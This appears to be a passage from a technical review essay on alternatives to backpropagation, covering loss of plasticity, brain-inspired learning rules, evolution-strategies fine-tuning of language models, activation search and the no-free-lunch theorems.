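The sideways part is twice as long as the useful part with 101 weights and 25 copies, and about 15,000 times as long with 7 billion weights and 30 copies. Making the two equal would take roughly as many copies as there are weights, which is no better than finite differences.

Perturbing each neuron's input instead of each weight reduces the time needed to estimate the gradient, according to *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025). That time grows with the number of perturbed quantities, and a layer with a million weights may have only a thousand neurons. These methods appeal mainly to people who build hardware that cannot run a network backwards.

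### Gradients in the outer loop

Some of the searches meant to improve on backpropagation are themselves trained by gradients, as its defenders sometimes point out, but others are not. MAML, DARTS and DiscoRL used meta-gradients, as did the training that gave language models in-context learning. But VeLO, VSML and the learned penalty behind DPO were found with evolution strategies (ES), and Lion with mutation and selection. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) lists meta-learning among the fields that use ES widely.

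Searches for better learning methods still largely depend on backpropagation. Nearly all the successful ones kept it in the inner loop, and the language models that now write candidate programs were trained with it.

### Loss of plasticity

The best-documented weakness of standard training is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

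Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. A convolutional network trained on the tasks in sequence classified up to 88% of test images correctly at first. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below a linear network's, whatever the learning rate. In another test, a simulated ant trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although its task had not changed.

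In these networks, weights kept growing and many units went dormant. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every example outputs zero and has zero slope, so its own weights receive no gradient and cannot recover by themselves.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The program keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, measured as the size of its output times the summed sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Periodically, the program resets the least useful unit that is not too new. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the network's output barely changes. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a network learned the 100 categories five at a time, and a layer of 512 units had one reset about every 200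 steps. Ordinary training ended 5% less accurate than retraining from scratch, and continual backpropagation closed this gap.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning needs a random component that gradient descent lacks. Their own results only partly support this. On the ImageNet tasks, an ordinary penalty on large weights let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks with no added randomness, although the same penalty worked less well for the ant. They also write that the problem "is not intrinsic to deep learning", and their remedy leaves the backward pass unchanged. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Gradient descent can train those too, so the gradient alone cannot be the cause. Loss of plasticity is therefore better evidence that training uses the gradient badly than that the gradient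 is the wrong signal.

Large models also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this loss in transformers with 5 to 314 million weights, both when they learned a series of languages and when the mix of languages stayed constant. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights.

### Memory and waiting

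Backpropagation stores activations in memory that could otherwise hold more examples. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems, each graphics chip could generate 1,024 answers at once with ES and 32 with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method. Part of that gap comes from the memory used by the optimiser's running averages, which a simpler optimiser could avoid storing.

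Layers also have to wait for their updates. In a network with 100 layers, a batch must pass up through all 100 and its errors must come back down through 99 before the first layer can change. Developers keep the chips busy in the meantime by sending more batches into the lower layers, which requires storing even more activations. These burdens make training slower and more expensive, but they do not limit what a network can eventually learn.

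### Data hunger and the argument from the brain

People learn from far less data than language models do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, a difference of roughly 150,000 times. The brain also seems to lack the machinery for backpropagation. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use it, partly because nobody had found neurons that send exact errors back along their own connections. Many critics conclude that the brain has a better learning rule and that researchers should look for it.

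One reply is that a child starts with the results of evolution, while a network starts with random weights. This reply supports the critics as much as it weakens their case. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have passed on mostly structure and ways of learning, which meta-learning also searches for.

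Another reply is that brains and language models face different problems, so a learning rule that suits brains may not suit language models. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has around 100,000 connections for every second of experience. A language model trained at the Chinchilla ratio has 20 tokens of text for every weight. Trained models can also learn a new function from a few dozen examples in a prompt while their weights are frozen, so slow weight change can produce a fast learner. The complaint about slow weight change is strongest when the prompt ends, however, because the model loses what it learned from those examples.

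Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, has changed his mind about it. In 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of the method and that researchers should throw it away and start again. In 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Hinton reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly worse on several small problems. When he left Google in 2023, he said that language models know far more than any person with about a hundredth as many connections, so backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. But a model could know more per connection and still need more data to learn, so his later view does not address the complaint about data.

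Brain-inspired rules have not yet shown an advantage at scale. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* collects the largest-scale results. Feedback alignment falls well short of backpropagation on ImageNet. Predictive coding, in which layers predict one another's activity and adjust to reduce the errors, matches backpropagation on small image networks, though one version uses about 100 times as much computation to do so. Newer versions come close to backpropagation on networks of about 15 layers trained on a reduced ImageNet. The survey lists no predictive-coding result on the full ImageNet or on a language model.

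### Fine-tuning language models without gradients

The most surprising recent results come from fine-tuning. When a model learns to reason, the reward often depends only on whether its final answer is right. Backpropagation cannot differentiate that reward through the sampled text, so PPO and GRPO differentiate a substitute built from the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Evolution strategies (ES) need only the score of each perturbed model.

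Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to every weight of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into a target with ordinary arithmetic. All methods had the same number of training evaluations:

| Accuracy on Countdown | Before | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
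| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average gain over all seven models (points) | | 17.9 | 21.4 | 36.4 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model and used one setting for ES, so poor tuning of the baselines is unlikely to explain why ES did better. But the table covers only one kind of puzzle, and the reinforcement learning methods rely on a gradient estimate designed for rewards that can't be differentiated. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where backpropagation can differentiate the loss directly.

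These gains seem impossible if 15,000 parts of each update are noise for every useful one. Dailey and colleagues explain them by the shape of the reward. Sideways movement does harm only where the reward curves downwards, and the expected gain per step is roughly:

```
gain ≈ α·‖g‖ − α²·tr(Q)/(2N)
```

Here g is the gradient and tr(Q) is the total downward curvature over all directions. The full formula also reduces the first term for jagged rewards and strong curvature. Suppose ‖g‖ is 1, α is 0.001 and tr(Q) is 6,000. With two copies the expected change is −0.0005, so the model gets worse. With 30 copies it is +0.0009, and with 300 it is +0.00099, so extra copies soon add little. Pretrained models are apparently flat enough in most directions for 30 copies to work.

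The same account explains a paradox Dailey and colleagues observed when training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the run, all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. The copies had moved far enough for curvature to hurt all of them, but those that moved in better directions lost less. Smaller perturbations produced some better copies but slowed progress, because tiny weight changes make accuracy jump erratically and hide the differences between directions. Moving towards the single best copy also worked less well than using the weighted average.

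Other researchers are more sceptical. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct ES ineffective and unstable at the scale of language models and argues for searching a much smaller space that contains useful directions. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that on school mathematics, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies and kept improving only with 32 or more. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights were less sensitive to the number of copies.

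### Larger populations and training from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues instead used far more copies. Perturbing a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix normally takes a million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, takes only 2,000 because it makes each perturbation by multiplying a random column by a random row. All copies share the main matrix multiplication and add only a small correction, so one chip can run a great many at once.

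A recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL, and 23% when trained with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight version from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The larger model has no GRPO comparison because the extra memory Adam needs made that run infeasible.

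They also trained a small language model from scratch without any gradients. Its weights were 8-bit integers, which ordinary backpropagation handles badly. With about a million copies per step, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by SGD on the same amount of data per step. The architectures differ, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. The ES run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, so ES is still an extremely inefficient substitute where backpropagation can compute a gradient. But the result suggests that ES can use extra computation to learn more from limited data.

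Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, if the perturbations shrink fast enough. Under those conditions ES estimates the same gradient that backpropagation computes, so its successes are weak evidence that this gradient is the wrong signal to train on. ES differs more from backpropagation when the objective has no usable gradient. Sarkar and colleagues used it to optimise the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used it to match a model's answers with its separate statements about whether it knows them.

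### Searching over activations

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, object that gradient descent settles in one solution without exploring others that might generalise better. Searching billions of weights is infeasible, so they search the activations, which are far fewer. For each training image, evolution adjusts the output of the first block of an untrained image network until the rest of the network gives the right label. It then fixes that output and moves on to the next block. The search uses populations of 240 candidates and runs for 300 generations on the first block. Gradient descent then trains a deeper network to reproduce these activations.

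| Test accuracy | SGD | Search over activations |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with distorted training images | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with distorted training images | 71.8% | 69.2% |

In the last two rows, the best version left the first block without targets of its own and trained it by backpropagation from the later blocks. Supervising every block gave 90.6% and 66.5%. The networks' internal signals differed greatly from those of networks trained by SGD, so the search found different solutions, but not better ones. The method still uses gradients to set every weight, so it replaces the source of the targets but keeps backpropagation inside each block.

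### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

People sometimes argue from the no-free-lunch theorems that no learning rule can beat backpropagation in general. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, no learner does better than any other on inputs it has not seen. For example, suppose a function takes two true-or-false inputs, and a learner has seen its value for three of the four combinations. Two functions fit the data, and they give different values for the fourth. If both are equally likely, either guess has a 50% chance of being right. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search methods in 1997.

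The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best on every conceivable task, so any discovered rule must owe its advantage to some match with the tasks it faces. A rule could still beat backpropagation on every task people care about. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions of twenty true-or-false inputs, and programs of up to 10,000 bits can compute fewer than 2 to the power of 10,001 of them. Nearly all the functions that the theorems average over are therefore patternless tables that nobody wants to learn. A rule could do worse than backpropagation on those and better on everything else, just as backpropagation presumably does compared with random guessing.

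The theorem about search also assumes a method that uses only the function's values at the points it has tried, whereas backpropagation uses the program that computes the function. The number of evaluations doesn't measure how long each one takes.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-author of the plasticity study, objects most to the split between training and use. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that large language models are a dead end because they do not keep learning from experience. Vegesna and Dahal want more exploration but would keep gradient descent for fitting the weights. Yom goes further and rejects gradient descent entirely.

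Qiu, Dailey and other researchers at Cognizant AI Lab present ES as a rival to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning. Dailey and colleagues call the mechanism a paradigm shift, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES may be necessary for superintelligence. Sarkar and colleagues make the broadest practical case, proposing ES as an alternative to backpropagation for training large models from start to finish, though their evidence is much stronger for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

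Gasnikov and colleagues, however, think gradient methods became the main tool for problems with very many variables because computing a gradient takes little computation. Developers of leading language models also rely on backpropagation, which supplies the gradients for every optimiser they have disclosed, including Muon and AdamW.
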